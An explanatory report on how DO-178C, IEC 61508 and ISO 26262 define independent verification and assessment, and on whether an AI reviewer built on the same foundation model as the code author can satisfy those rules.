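# Verification-independence rules in DO-178C, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 applied to AI assessment tools

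## Why safety standards require someone other than the author to check

DO-178C covers software in aircraft, IEC 61508 covers industrial control systems, and ISO 26262 covers electronics in cars. These safety standards set out how engineers should develop and check systems whose failure could kill people, and each requires someone other than the author to do some of the checks. For the most dangerous functions, the checker may have to come from another department or company. The committees that wrote these rules had human authors and checkers in mind. Engineers now use AI models to write software and to review it, sometimes the same model for both, and it is unclear whether such a review counts as a check by someone else.

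### What the three standards govern

Two industry bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, jointly wrote DO-178C and finished it in 2011. A company that wants approval for a new aircraft or engine must satisfy the airworthiness regulations, and DO-178C is a recognised, but not legally required, way to do so for software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recognises it in its notice *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), which lets applicants propose another route if it gives an equivalent level of software safety.

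IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, applies much more widely. It covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, such as the controller that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure rises. Under the draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, companies can apply the standard directly, and committees can base standards for particular industries on it. The second edition, from 2010, is still in force. The IEC closed voting on a third in November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts publication in early 2027.

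ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Car makers and their suppliers follow it voluntarily, but in the United States car makers must also certify their own vehicles against federal performance standards. A federal standard sets a test that the finished car must pass, while ISO 26262 prescribes a process for designing it. Van Eikema Hommes (2016) also classifies DO-178C as a process standard in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a comparison written for the US road safety regulator.

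| | DO-178C | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Software in aircraft and engines | Electronic safety systems in any industry | Electrical and electronic systems in production road vehicles |
| Edition discussed here | 2011 | 2010 | 2018 |
| Grades of rigour | Software levels A to E, A strictest | Safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, 4 strictest | Automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D, D strictest |
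| What sets the grade | The worst effect of a failure | The risk that the safety function has to remove | Severity, exposure and controllability |

### How the possible harm sets the grade

Aviation has the simplest scheme because it grades software only by how severe the outcome of a failure could be. Software is Level A if its failure could bring down the aircraft, and Level D if its failure would at worst add slightly to the crew's workload. The developer has to show evidence of meeting 71 objectives for Level A and 26 for Level D.

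In a car, two further ratings can lower the grade: how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver could recover. Van Eikema Hommes applies the first edition of ISO 26262 to a case in which a driver leaves adaptive cruise control on while taking a curved exit ramp, the radar loses track of the car ahead, and the two cars collide. The severity rating is the highest possible. But the situation is uncommon, and the standard's tables rate the loss of a driver-assistance system as easy to control, so the combined result falls below ASIL A, where the standard imposes no safety requirements. The final grade must reflect the worst driving situation for that hazard, so it could still be higher. Van Eikema Hommes found it unclear what evidence supported the controllability rating.

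Under IEC 61508, a SIL 3 shutdown function that acts only rarely must fail on fewer than one demand in a thousand, and a SIL 4 function on fewer than one in ten thousand. Engineers can estimate this figure for a relay from records of how relays wear out. Software doesn't wear out and fails only because of mistakes in it, so DO-178C rejects failure-rate calculations for software.

Aviation authorities have a target for catastrophic failures of about one in a billion per flight-hour. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, shows how such a figure could be derived. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failures apiece, and none of these should happen in the life of the fleet, each failure can occur at a rate of no more than roughly one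 in a billion per hour. Yet the objectives for Level A software concern correctness, and a higher level mostly adds more of these objectives. This raises the question of how more checking for correctness lowers the rate of failure.

Rushby's answer uses the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it would never cause a safety failure however long it flew. In simplified form:

P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(it fails, given that it is imperfect)

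Aircraft certification in effect assumes that imperfect software will fail, which sets the second factor to 1. The result then depends on the first factor, the chance that the software is imperfect, and the evidence for that comes from reviews, analyses and tests. Rushby, writing about the previous edition, DO-178B, doubted that it reduced this chance to one in a billion. Known incidents, together with the heavy testing of aircraft as whole systems, suggested something closer to one in ten thousand. If that is even roughly right, the quality of the checking matters a great deal, and a reviewer who contributes nothing does not reduce the chance of imperfection, even though the paperwork looks the same.

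### Four activities that are easy to confuse

*Verification* means checking that the output of a development step is correct and meets that step's requirements. For example, an engineer can verify source code by reading it line by line against its requirements or by running tests on it.

*Quality assurance* concerns the process. A quality engineer checks whether the review took place as planned and on the right version of the code, and whether someone closed the problems it raised. The engineer may have no opinion on whether the code is right. EASA lists verification and quality assurance as separate processes.

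A *functional safety assessment* is a judgement, based on evidence, of whether a system achieves the safety required of it. The assessor examines the requirements, design, test results and records of earlier reviews. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 use this term. DO-178C has no activity of that name, and the nearest thing in aviation is the certification authority's oversight of the project.

*Tool qualification* is the process of showing that a tool engineers use can be trusted for a stated purpose, so that nobody has to check its output again. In aviation, DO-330, a companion document to DO-178C, governs this process, with its own objectives and evidence.

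Confusing process audits, tool qualification and independent verification causes problems when AI does the checking. An audit confirming that an AI review took place does not show whether the review was any good. A qualified tool can still be the wrong choice for a check that requires independence from the author.

### Why the author's own check is not enough

Authors overlook their own mistakes. Suppose a requirement reads, "If the airspeed signal is lost, use the last valid value for two seconds." A programmer takes "last valid value" to mean the last value received, even if the sensor had flagged it as bad, and writes code to match. Rereading the code will not help the programmer much, because it agrees with their misreading of the requirement. A second person may read the requirement differently and ask which meaning was intended.

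Authors also have an interest in passing their own work, because a failed review takes time and money and may embarrass them. Entire teams can share this interest. Van Eikema Hommes points to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, and expects a development team to present reviewers with strong evidence that it has met its safety goal.

A colleague may well catch a sentence the author misread, but that colleague has the same manager and delivery date as the author. An outside firm has less at stake in the schedule but also knows less about the product. Van Eikema Hommes raises this last problem in criticizing ISO 26262's independent reviews, arguing that reviewers who are truly independent of a design may lack the experience to see what is wrong with it. A company may also have only a few experts in each field, already busy on several projects. Van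 Eikema Hommes suggests relying more on good engineering practice within the team instead.

American aviation has long faced this trade-off. The Federal Aviation Administration delegates much of its oversight to "designated engineering representatives", whom it approves but who often work for the companies they oversee. Rushby grants that this looks like a conflict of interest, but argues that insiders know their systems better than visitors do and that there are more of them. He also worried about work outsourced to companies with no tradition of safety, where the representatives are external consultants and may lack that inside knowledge. Distance from the author is therefore worth having, but a more distant checker may know less about the system, so a rule that demanded as much distance as possible would be a bad one.

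### Organisational and technical independence

Engineers use "independence" in two senses. *Organisational independence* means that the people, departments or companies that check a thing are separate from those that make it. *Technical independence* means that no shared cause would make the maker and the checker fail together. An organisation chart will usually show the first kind but never the second.

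A *common-cause failure* occurs when one shared cause makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail. Older aircraft ran the autopilot and the flight management system on separate computers, so a fault in one was unlikely to disable the other. Newer designs put many functions on a shared computer, and their engineers have to demonstrate that a fault cannot spread. The IEC has added requirements on common-cause failures to the coming edition of Part 2 of IEC 61508, which covers hardware.

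Suppose a programmer and a reviewer each misread one requirement in a hundred. If their errors are independent, both will misread the same requirement about once in ten thousand. If they misread for the same reason, such as an ambiguous sentence that misleads everyone with their training, the rate could be as high as one in a hundred, in which case the review would catch none of the programmer's misreadings. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the errors are independent, which somebody has to establish.

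With human checkers, organisational separation also brings some technical separation, because two people from different departments have usually had different teachers and made different mistakes. This was a reasonable assumption but not a guarantee, since both may have read the same textbook.

### Foundation models and AI assessment tools

A *foundation model* is a large AI model trained on broad data, on which many separate products are built, including today's chatbots and coding assistants. An *AI assessment tool* uses a learned model to review, test or judge engineering work against requirements. General-purpose coding assistants already review source code and draft tests. In aviation, the publicly described tools made for certification work deal mostly with documents.

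Ten AI systems, chosen from 50 submissions, reached the final of EASA's "AI Olympics" competition in Cologne in September 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the finalists included Xcert AI, which helps engineers with certification and compliance requirements, and another system that analyses aviation safety reports. Nothing in the article suggests that either tool had replaced an independent reviewer, which would go far beyond helping an engineer find the right rule.

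*Evaluation of an AI-aided Document Framework for Certification* (Stoppa, Katabathula and Frank, 2025) describes work at the German Aerospace Center on a database of aviation rules that could support separate tools for checking the quality of requirements, finding gaps in development data and running partial safety analyses. The project had only begun to fill the database, so there are no results yet on how well such tools perform. Stoppa and colleagues expect both manufacturers and certification authorities to use the requirements checker. If both did, an error made by the tool could get past the manufacturer and then the regulator.

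They also name four aviation chatbots already online, including Aviation-GPT and Aviator-GPT, and describe all four as versions of OpenAI's GPT models with further training on aviation material. A company that wrote a document with one and reviewed it with another would be using two products from two suppliers, but both might run on the same model. A *same-model assessor* is an assessment tool built on the same foundation model that produced the work under review.

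Rushby judged DO-178B effective at removing programming errors but very expensive, so he wanted more of the work automated.

### The example used throughout

A foundation model, M, drafts source code for a Level A flight-control function. Engineer A reads the draft and accepts it. Engineer B then uses a new session of M, with no record of the first, to review the code against its low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from directly. The review lists no discrepancies. The company submits it for *certification credit*, meaning that it asks the authority to accept the review as satisfying one of DO-178C's objectives.

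This case involves two engineers, who could work in different departments, but only one model, M. The fresh session starts without the earlier conversation, but it has the same training and internal parameters, so whatever led M to treat "last valid value" as "last value received" may still be there when M checks the code.

Reviewing code against its requirements cannot show that the requirements are right. Rushby found that essentially all known flight-software failures came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. Code review still matters, because it may be part of the reason programming errors are rare in service.

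Whether an alternative method earns credit also depends on the purpose of the objective it replaces. DO-178B let applicants propose an alternative if it met the "intent" of an objective, but Rushby points out that the intent was mostly unwritten. For example, one Level A objective requires tests, derived from the requirements, that exercise the branches of the code to a demanding standard. Its obvious purpose is thorough testing, but it also forces the requirements to be nearly as detailed as the code and exposes code that no requirements-based test can reach. A substitute that only tested thoroughly would lose those other two benefits, perhaps without anyone noticing. An AI review offered in place of a human one could lose unwritten benefits in the same way.

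In a similar case under IEC 61508, M drafts the logic of a SIL 3 shutdown function that closes a chemical plant's feed valves when reactor pressure gets too high, and a fresh session of M then carries out the functional safety assessment. Under ISO 26262, M drafts the software for a car's ASIL D braking function, and a fresh session of M performs one of the *confirmation measures*, the standard's term for the reviews, audits and assessments that require a stated degree of independence.

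## Verification independence in DO-178C

DO-178C requires only modest independence. The person who checks an item must be someone other than the person who wrote it, but the two can share an office, a manager and a deadline. The definition also includes a phrase about tools, and a company that wanted credit for a review done by an AI model would have to rely on that phrase.

### The definition

DO-178C defines independence as a separation of responsibilities that ensures objective evaluation. "Objective" here means unbiased, but DO-178C also uses the noun "objective" for each thing a developer has to show. RTCA sells the standard, so the definition given here is from a free summary in *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a white paper by LDRA, which makes software testing tools.

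For verification, someone other than the developer of an item must check it, regardless of job title. Two programmers on the same team can review each other's modules without belonging to a verification department, but a member of that department who wrote a module could not be its independent reviewer.

The definition then allows a company to use a tool to achieve equivalence to the human verification activity. Section 6.2.e, in the chapter on verification, repeats both the rule about people and the allowance for tools. Neither passage sets a test for equivalence. LDRA reads the allowance to mean that a properly qualified tool can meet the independence requirement without a separate person, but it sells such tools and so has an interest in that reading. People disagree about whether the allowance could cover a same-model assessor.

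For quality assurance, independence also includes the authority to ensure corrective action. A quality engineer who finds that a review never took place must be able to make the project do it. The part on verification has no such condition, so a code reviewer can be independent without any power to delay a release. Only the part on verification allows the use of tools.

All of this is older than DO-178C. The *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote for its own engineers, lists the glossary terms that were new or different in DO-178C (2011), and "independence" is not among them. The phrase about tools therefore goes back at least to DO-178B, which RTCA published in 1992. According to *Who Verifies the Builder* (2026), the people who developed independent verification did not anticipate a non-human producer, whose verifier may fail in the same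 ways.

The committee added a clarification of verification independence to section 6.2. The FAA told its engineers to make sure developers were following it, especially for tests based on low-level requirements. The person who coded those requirements is not allowed to write the tests for them.

### How the rule binds a company

DO-178C is only one recognised route to approval, so independence is not a legal requirement in itself. But a company that takes this route "must follow it in all applicable respects", according to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (AC 20-115D, 2017), the counterpart of EASA's AMC 20-115D. The company should satisfy every objective for its software level, so it can't drop an independent review of Level A code for lack of reviewers.

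Both authorities also let companies with established DO-178B processes keep using them for new software. The processes must have no known deficiencies, and the company must already have used them on a certified product at the same or a higher software level. Neither the processes nor the development environment may have changed significantly. Replacing human reviewers with a foundation model would presumably be a significant change, so a company could not easily add an AI reviewer to an old process and still qualify.

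### Which objectives need a second person

DO-178C sets independence requirements objective by objective, not for all verification. The ten tables in Annex A list the objectives and show the software levels at which each applies. A filled circle means that the developer must satisfy the objective with independence, while an open circle means that the developer must still satisfy it but the author may do the check.

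Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, from another maker of testing tools, gives these totals:

| Software level | Objectives | Objectives requiring independence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 33 |
| B | 69 | 21 |
| C | 62 | 8 |
| D | 26 | 5 |

The total objective counts in the first column are close to settled, although Holloway, in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, a NASA paper on the reasoning behind DO-178C, counts 63 at Level C. The counts of objectives requiring independence, in the second column, are less certain. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, went through the Level B objectives one at a time and found 13 verification objectives that require independence. The quality assurance table adds five, for a total of 18, three fewer than Rapita Systems counts. A lower set of totals is also in circulation (30, 18, 5 and 2 for Levels A to D), and its Level B figure matches this tally.

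Both sets of totals give the same differences between levels. Thirteen more objectives require independence at Level B than at Level C, which matches the number of verification objectives that Holloway and Graydon found. Therefore, no verification objective requires independence at Level C. Whoever writes Level C software may also review it, even though Rapita Systems gives "major" as the failure condition for that level.

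Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but it requires independence for twelve more. The two levels therefore differ mainly in who does the checking. This fits the analysis by Holloway and Graydon, who treat every difference between the levels as a matter of confidence. Level A code has to meet the same standard of correctness, but the developer needs stronger grounds for believing that it does, and DO-178C provides them mainly by having someone other than the developer check more of the work.

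Six of the thirteen Level B objectives that require independence concern the software's requirements. High-level requirements describe what the software must do, and engineers refine them into low-level requirements. For both kinds, someone other than the author has to check that they comply with the level above, that they are accurate and consistent, and that their algorithms are accurate. Two more objectives require independent checks that the source code and the executable code each comply with the low-level requirements. Another two concern configuration data files. The last three concern test coverage, meaning how much of the program the tests exercised: its statements, its decisions, and the connections between its components.

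Other objectives at Level B don't require a second person. Whoever wrote the high-level requirements may also confirm that they follow the company's standards, can be verified, and each trace back to a system requirement. The committee may have required independence where the checker has to interpret a requirement, and left it out where the check is closer to clerical. That would explain most of the list, but not the coverage objectives, which require independence even though counting which statements have run involves little interpretation.

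The committee's own reasons are hard to recover. Holloway calls DO-178C "mostly rationale-free". Holloway and Graydon report that committee members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed much less on why, and less still on why each objective belonged at a particular level. Anyone who argues from the purpose of an independence requirement therefore relies on a purpose that the committee may never have settled.

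### One objective worked through

The first row of Table A-5 requires source code to comply with low-level requirements. The rows in Annex A only summarize the objectives, as the Forum for Aeronautical Software (2022) points out in a paper on two other rows of the same table. The Forum is a user group run by RTCA and EUROCAE, and its papers are not official policy. Under the full objective in section 6.3.4.a, the reviewer has to establish that the code implements the low-level requirements accurately and completely and contains no undocumented functions.

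This objective requires independence at Levels A and B. At Level C the author may do the check, and at Level D the objective does not apply.

The requirement from the previous section is that the software must use the last valid airspeed value for two seconds if the signal is lost. On an ordinary Level A project, Engineer A writes the code and Engineer B reviews it. B finds the line that stores the airspeed and checks under what condition it runs. B also checks what starts the two-second timer and what the software does when the timer runs out. B might find that the code stores each reading before checking the sensor's validity flag, so a reading the sensor has marked as bad can become the "last valid value". B would then record a discrepancy, A would correct the code, and B would check the new version.

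The company records the outcome in its Software Verification Results, a set of records that DO-178C requires. According to LDRA, the company must provide evidence that the reviewer had no part in developing the item, and its plans must show how it separates the two responsibilities. A quality engineer can then use the records to confirm that A did not approve A's own code.

Suppose, as in the running example, that model M drafted the code and A accepted it. If B reads the code against the requirement and uses M only for suggestions, B is still doing the verification. If B only starts a new session of M and files its answer, the records will show a second person's name, but B will not have checked the code. The company would then have to argue that M's review is equivalent to a human one.

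### Discussion paper 19

DO-248C, a companion volume to DO-178C, contains the main official explanation of independence. It has 84 frequently asked questions, 21 discussion papers and a short rationale. The committee that wrote DO-178C approved the contents of DO-248C, and both the FAA and EASA name it as a supporting document. It clarifies DO-178C but adds no requirements.

According to LDRA's summary of Discussion paper 19, independence is meant to prevent a single misinterpretation from affecting both design and verification. This aim is narrower than avoiding bias, because an impartial reviewer could still share the author's misreading, and the separation would then fail to serve its purpose.

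Suppose A, the programmer, believes that "last valid value" means the last value received, and also writes the test. The test supplies a valid reading of 250 knots, then a reading of 90 knots that the sensor marks as bad, and then cuts the signal. A expects the software to use 90, and it does, so the test passes. An engineer who understood the requirement correctly would expect 250, and the test would fail. For this reason, someone other than the programmer has to develop the tests based on low-level requirements wherever the objective calls for independence.

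The person who designed or coded the software may, however, write tests based on high-level requirements, because developing those requirements is generally more collaborative. This argument is weaker because, although a private misreading is less likely to survive discussion among several people, the whole group may have settled on the wrong meaning. The list that Holloway and Graydon compiled for Level B makes the same distinction, since it includes the objective that executable code comply with low-level requirements but not the matching objective for high-level requirements.

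DO-178C is stricter about parameter data, values that engineers keep in a file separate from the program so they can adjust the software without rewriting it. Someone who did not create the file must verify it, and another independent reviewer must check that the verification was done properly. The Forum for Aeronautical Software explains that such files can be large and complex, so the committee added an objective requiring evidence that verification had covered every element. Without that evidence, a file of several thousand values could pass a review that looked careful even if nobody had checked half of them.

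Discussion paper 19 also states that a separate company or reporting structure is unnecessary. *Who Verifies the Builder* notes that the engineering standard IEEE 1012, by contrast, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence of the verifying organisation. DO-178C does not require a reviewer to have a separate manager or budget. LDRA nevertheless recommends an independent verification team, either inside the company or from an outside supplier. A company might have good reasons to follow that advice, but DO-178C does not require it.

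The Forum for Aeronautical Software interprets independence the same way in DO-330, the companion document on tool qualification. *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024) discusses the tests that show whether a tool works as its users need. For tools at the two most demanding qualification levels, the people who write those tests should not be the people who developed the tool. The Forum again bases independence on who made the item under verification, and does not mention departments or companies.

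LDRA's summary of discussion paper 19 recommends using different personnel or tools for verification than for development, to avoid misinterpretations. Taken literally, this would count against using M for both jobs. But the summary is a vendor's paraphrase of an explanatory paper, so it can't settle what DO-178C requires. It does suggest that the committee saw that a shared tool could carry a mistake from development into verification.

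### CAST-26

Certification authorities addressed independence before DO-178C. The Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), an international group of regulators that first met in 1990 to comment on the draft of DO-178B, later wrote position papers, including CAST-26 on verification independence. Rapita Systems still refers readers to CAST-26 for the boundaries of the term.

CAST-26 has little formal weight today. According to the FAA's page *Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST)*, the group's papers were "neither policy nor guidance documents". The group has been inactive since October 2016, and the FAA has removed the links to its past papers.

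*DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012) records that one aim of the revision that led to DO-178C was to bring guidance from CAST papers and similar sources into a document that regulators and industry had agreed on. Discussion paper 19 covers the same subject as CAST-26 and was probably part of that effort. It is a better authority than CAST-26 for a DO-178C project because the committee approved it and regulators still refer to the volume that contains it.

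### NASA's 1999 survey

In the late 1990s, the FAA received complaints that software approval cost too much and that some required steps achieved little, so it commissioned a team of outside experts to investigate. At a 1998 workshop, people from industry and government raised more than 200 concerns, which the team condensed into 14 issues. One was that the value of some activities in DO-178B was unclear, and the team chose to ask about independence, among other activities, in a survey.

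*Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports the results of a questionnaire with more than 200 questions. The questionnaire reached over 400 people who developed or approved aviation software, of whom 300 responded. The report has a section on independence, as well as sections on test coverage, traceability, quality assurance and tool qualification.

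A questionnaire of this kind mostly collects opinions. Engineers might value independent review because they have seen it catch serious mistakes, or because they have always worked that way, and it is hard to tell which from a survey.

The sample was also not random, because Hayhurst and colleagues had no public list of aviation software engineers to draw from. They approached companies through workshop attendance lists, RTCA membership lists and FAA offices. They included only companies in the United States and called their findings preliminary.

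Even a perfect sample could not have shown how many errors independent reviewers catch that authors miss, or whether a reviewer from another department catches more than a colleague from the author's own. To find out, researchers would have to give the same faulty code to different kinds of reviewer and count the errors each one found.

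## Independent assessment in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262

Under DO-178C, a checker can share the author's office and manager. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 prohibit this for the most dangerous functions, but only for certain activities, mainly the functional safety assessment. Their independence rules deal much less with routine checks of designs and code.

### What an assessor judges

The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), a guide from a British industry group, distinguishes functional safety assessment from verification, validation and audit. Verification checks the output of a single step, validation compares the finished system with the whole safety specification, and an audit examines whether people followed suitable procedures. The assessor uses the results of all three as evidence, but must also judge whether the safety requirements were complete and sufficient.

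Many of the worst mistakes occur in the requirements. The Association cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive that traced almost half of serious incidents to specification errors, similar to Rushby's finding about flight software. Assessors commonly find that a specification omits how often the safety function will have to act, how fast it must respond, or what counts as success. If the specification for the reactor in the running example required the feed valves to close on high pressure but omitted how quickly they must close or how much they may leak once closed, code that fully met it could still let the reactor burst.

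*Functional Safety*, a university course text (Lundteigen, 2026), describes a short assessment in which one or two people prepare for a few days, then spend a day or two on a visit and interviews. They spot-check the main documents, such as the hazard study and the safety specification, and write a report listing their findings and who must act on them. According to the Association, the assessors end by recommending acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

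Nobody reads everything, so the quality of an assessment depends heavily on whether the assessor notices gaps. The Association warns that the most serious failures to comply tend to be in areas the project never addressed. It expects whoever is accountable for the assessment to have expert competence and to do more than complete a checklist.

### Persons, departments and organisations

IEC 61508 divides a system's life into phases, from the first concept to decommissioning, and defines independence in relation to the phase under assessment. The definitions are in Part 4, clauses 3.8.10 to 3.8.12. In slightly shortened form, a December 1997 draft of the first edition, IEC (1997), defines them like this:

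- An *independent person* is separate and distinct from the activities of that phase and has no direct responsibility for them.
- An *independent department* is separate and distinct from the departments responsible for those activities.
- An *independent organisation* is separate and distinct, "by management and other resources", from the organisations responsible for them.

The first definition excludes some people whom DO-178C would accept. A project manager who wrote none of the code could review it under DO-178C, which excludes only the developer of the item. Under IEC 61508, the same manager is not independent because they are directly responsible for the work. The definition covers only the phase being assessed, so an engineer who worked on the hazard study could still assess the software design if they had no part in the design and no responsibility for it.

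Only the third definition explains what the separation consists of. On a literal reading, two departments could share a director and a budget and still count as separate.

All three definitions concern people and the groups they work in. None contains a phrase like the one in DO-178C that allows a tool to be used as the equivalent of a human check.

### How the SIL sets the minimum

Clause 8 of Part 1 contains two tables of minimum independence for assessors. Table 5 covers the design and construction of the safety system, including its software, and depends on the SIL. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, from a maker of plant control systems that also sells assessments, explains the 2010 version. With its codes put into words, the table is:

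| Assessor | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | X: enough | X1: enough in simpler cases | Y: not enough | Y: not enough |
| Independent department | No requirement | X2: needed in harder cases | X1: enough in simpler cases | Y: not enough |
| Independent organisation | No requirement | No requirement | X2: needed in harder cases | X: needed |

X marks the minimum level of independence, and Y marks an insufficient level. X1 and X2 are alternative minimums, so a SIL 2 or SIL 3 project has to determine which one applies. If X2 applies, an assessor at the X1 level is not independent enough.

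The 1997 draft of Part 1, IEC (1997), lists five factors that tend to make the stricter option more appropriate:

- little previous experience with a similar design
- greater complexity
- a more novel design
- more novel technology
- a lack of standardised design features

The draft does not weight these factors or specify how many must be present. Where no industry-specific standard exists, the project should record the reasons for its choice. Yokogawa simplifies this by describing the stricter option as preferable, which makes it sound optional, but under the draft a company with a complex and new design cannot choose the less strict option just because the assessor is cheaper.

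An annex to the draft on competence also recommends that the newer or less tried a design is, the more rigorously a company should specify and assess the competence of the people working on it. A new design therefore needs an assessor who is more independent and more expert, but few people outside the project are likely to know much about it. Van Eikema Hommes raised this difficulty about independent reviewers in the car industry.

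The 1997 draft had the same pattern of levels as the 2010 edition but used the codes HR and NR instead of X and Y. Elsewhere in IEC 61508, HR and NR stand for "highly recommended" and "not recommended", and Lundteigen explains that a company can depart from such a recommendation if it justifies doing so. Yokogawa's terms for X and Y, "minimum required" and "insufficient", leave less room for departures.

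A safety system often performs several functions with different SILs. The highest SIL among them determines how independent the assessor must be, so adding one SIL 3 function to a system of SIL 1 functions can rule out the assessor the company had planned to use.

Table 4 covers most of the rest of the system's life, including the hazard study, installation and operation. It uses the consequence of an accident in place of the SIL, presumably because a project has no SIL until it has studied the hazards. The 1997 draft gives four typical consequences:

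| Consequence | Typical harm | Minimum assessor |
|---|---|---|
| A | Minor injury | Independent person |
| B | Serious permanent injury, or one death | Independent person or department |
| C | Several deaths | Independent department or organisation |
| D | Very many deaths | Independent organisation |

The same five factors decide between the two options for consequences B and C.

Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) emphasises self-confirmation bias as the reason for requiring independence. Higher risk calls for stronger protection against people confirming what they already believe, as well as against technical error. Its author, a consultant who trains engineers in the standard, finds that companies often misunderstand the step from SIL 2 to SIL 3 and discover the problem late in a project, when the assessor may already be working inside the delivery team. This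 is one trainer's impression, from a firm that offers to act as the independent organisation, but the table does show that an independent person can be enough at SIL 2 and never is at SIL 3.

### When an internal body counts as an independent organisation

An "independent organisation" can be part of the same company as the developers. A note to clause 8.2.12 in the draft of the first edition of IEC 61508 allows a company to use its own people if they are skilled in risk assessment and safety systems, and if their management and other resources are separate from those of the main development. The IEC repeated this in explanatory text from 2005, which Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* reproduces.

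An oil company might, for instance, have a central safety office with its own director, staff and budget. If the engineers designing a new platform control none of these, the office could count as an independent organisation even though it belongs to the same company. But the case for independence is much weaker if the platform's project manager pays for the office's time and can choose which of its staff to use.

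Conversely, according to the note, some companies will have to hire an outside organisation even where the table asks only for an independent person or department. In a firm of six engineers, for example, all six may have worked on the design.

So IEC 61508 doesn't strictly require an outside company even at SIL 4, though Lundteigen reports that one often carries out the assessment. Yokogawa offers to assess safety systems of any make, which would include its own. In that case, ownership would again matter less than whether its assessors had management and resources separate from those of the people who engineered the system.

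### Verification under IEC 61508

The tables in clause 8 apply to the people who carry out functional safety assessments. The definitions of independent person, department and organisation mention assessment and validation, but not verification. The 61508 Association describes verification as part of the normal engineering quality process, which engineers do through checking, review, inspection or testing. Its record might be just a marked-up drawing or a completed checklist.

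An assessor can still object if authors approve their own work. The Association's sample questions for an early assessment include whether the project team has enough independence for verification, validation and assessment. But the assessor has to judge what is enough without a table of minimum levels for verification.

DO-178C attaches its main independence rules to individual checks of requirements and code. IEC 61508 is less exact about those checks but can require someone from another department or organisation to judge the result.

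The next edition will narrow this difference. The current Part 1, IEC (2010), dates from 30 April 2010. The IEC's 2025 draft of its replacement adds an Annex B with separate tables of minimum independence for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment. The annex is normative, so a company must follow it to claim conformity. The IEC's draft of Part 4 also adds definitions covering levels of independence. The version put to the vote that closed in November 2026 kept the annex. IEC also lists more detailed competence requirements among the changes. A project that will still be running when the new edition appears would be wise to plan for independent verification as well as independent assessment.

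### The SIL 3 shutdown function with human checkers

Suppose people do all the work on the reactor shutdown function. An engineer in the plant's control department writes the logic that closes the feed valves when the pressure gets too high, and a colleague in the same department checks it. This check is verification, so clause 8 sets no minimum level of independence for it. But at SIL 3 an independent person, however senior or careful, is not enough for the functional safety assessment, so the colleague cannot carry it out.

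The next candidate is the company's process safety department, but to use it the company would have to show that X1 applies. It could point out that it has run similar reactors for years, that the logic only compares one pressure with one limit, and that the engineers built the logic from standard library functions on a controller they know well. If the plant is the first to run a new reaction on an unfamiliar controller, X2 is more appropriate and the assessment should go to an independent organisation, such as an outside firm or a central safety office like the oil company's.

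The hazard study may need a different assessor from the shutdown logic. If a burst reactor could kill several people, Table 4 again allows either an independent department or an independent organisation. If it could kill very many, Table 4 requires an independent organisation. A SIL 3 function can still help prevent an accident of that size, because its SIL depends on the risk that function must remove, and a relief valve or other protection may remove the rest. The process safety department could then be independent enough to assess the logic but not the hazard study that produced its requirements.

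The assessor will need to ask questions that the colleague's check did not cover. Lundteigen's sample checklist includes whether the project has calculated the response time for each hazardous event, whether outputs stay in a safe state until someone resets the system, and whether redundant inputs run through separate cards so that one fault can't disable them all. For the reactor, the assessor might compare how long the valves take to close with how fast pressure could rise. If the valves take ten seconds and the pressure can reach a dangerous level in six, the function will fail even if the logic matches its specification exactly.

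### Confirmation measures in ISO 26262

Part 2 of ISO 26262:2018 contains the rules for confirmation reviews, functional safety audits and functional safety assessments. 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, written for engineers working on electronic parking brakes, summarizes these rules. The note is a machine translation from Chinese, so it is more useful for the structure of the rules than for their exact wording.

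A confirmation review examines one important work product, such as the hazard analysis, the safety plan or the safety case (the argument that the vehicle system is safe). Under clause 6.4.10.3, the reviewer checks that the work product is correct, complete, consistent and adequate against the requirements of ISO 26262. A project can start each review as soon as the work product is ready, but must finish all of them before production begins.

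A functional safety audit examines the process. The auditor compares the activities performed against those in the safety plan and checks that the documents required by the plan exist. The auditor also examines the reasons for omitting or changing any of the standard's activities, and may recommend improvements.

A functional safety assessment covers the work products, the processes, and whether the safety measures are suitable and effective. For example, the assessor of a braking project has to catch a warning light that comes on too late to help the driver, even if the project's documents are complete. 42how goes further and claims that reviews and audits consider only whether the project developed the safety measures according to the standard, not whether the measures are reasonable. This distinction is probably too sharp for reviews, since a reviewer judging whether a safety concept is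 adequate can hardly avoid considering whether it would work.

The assessor uses the results of the earlier reviews and audits. On simpler projects, the company can combine the reviews, audits and assessment. If a project needs an assessment, planning for it must start by the beginning of system-level development. The assessor then works progressively through the project and finishes before release for production. According to the 61508 Association, a late assessment takes as much effort as a progressive one but finds faults after other engineers have built on them.

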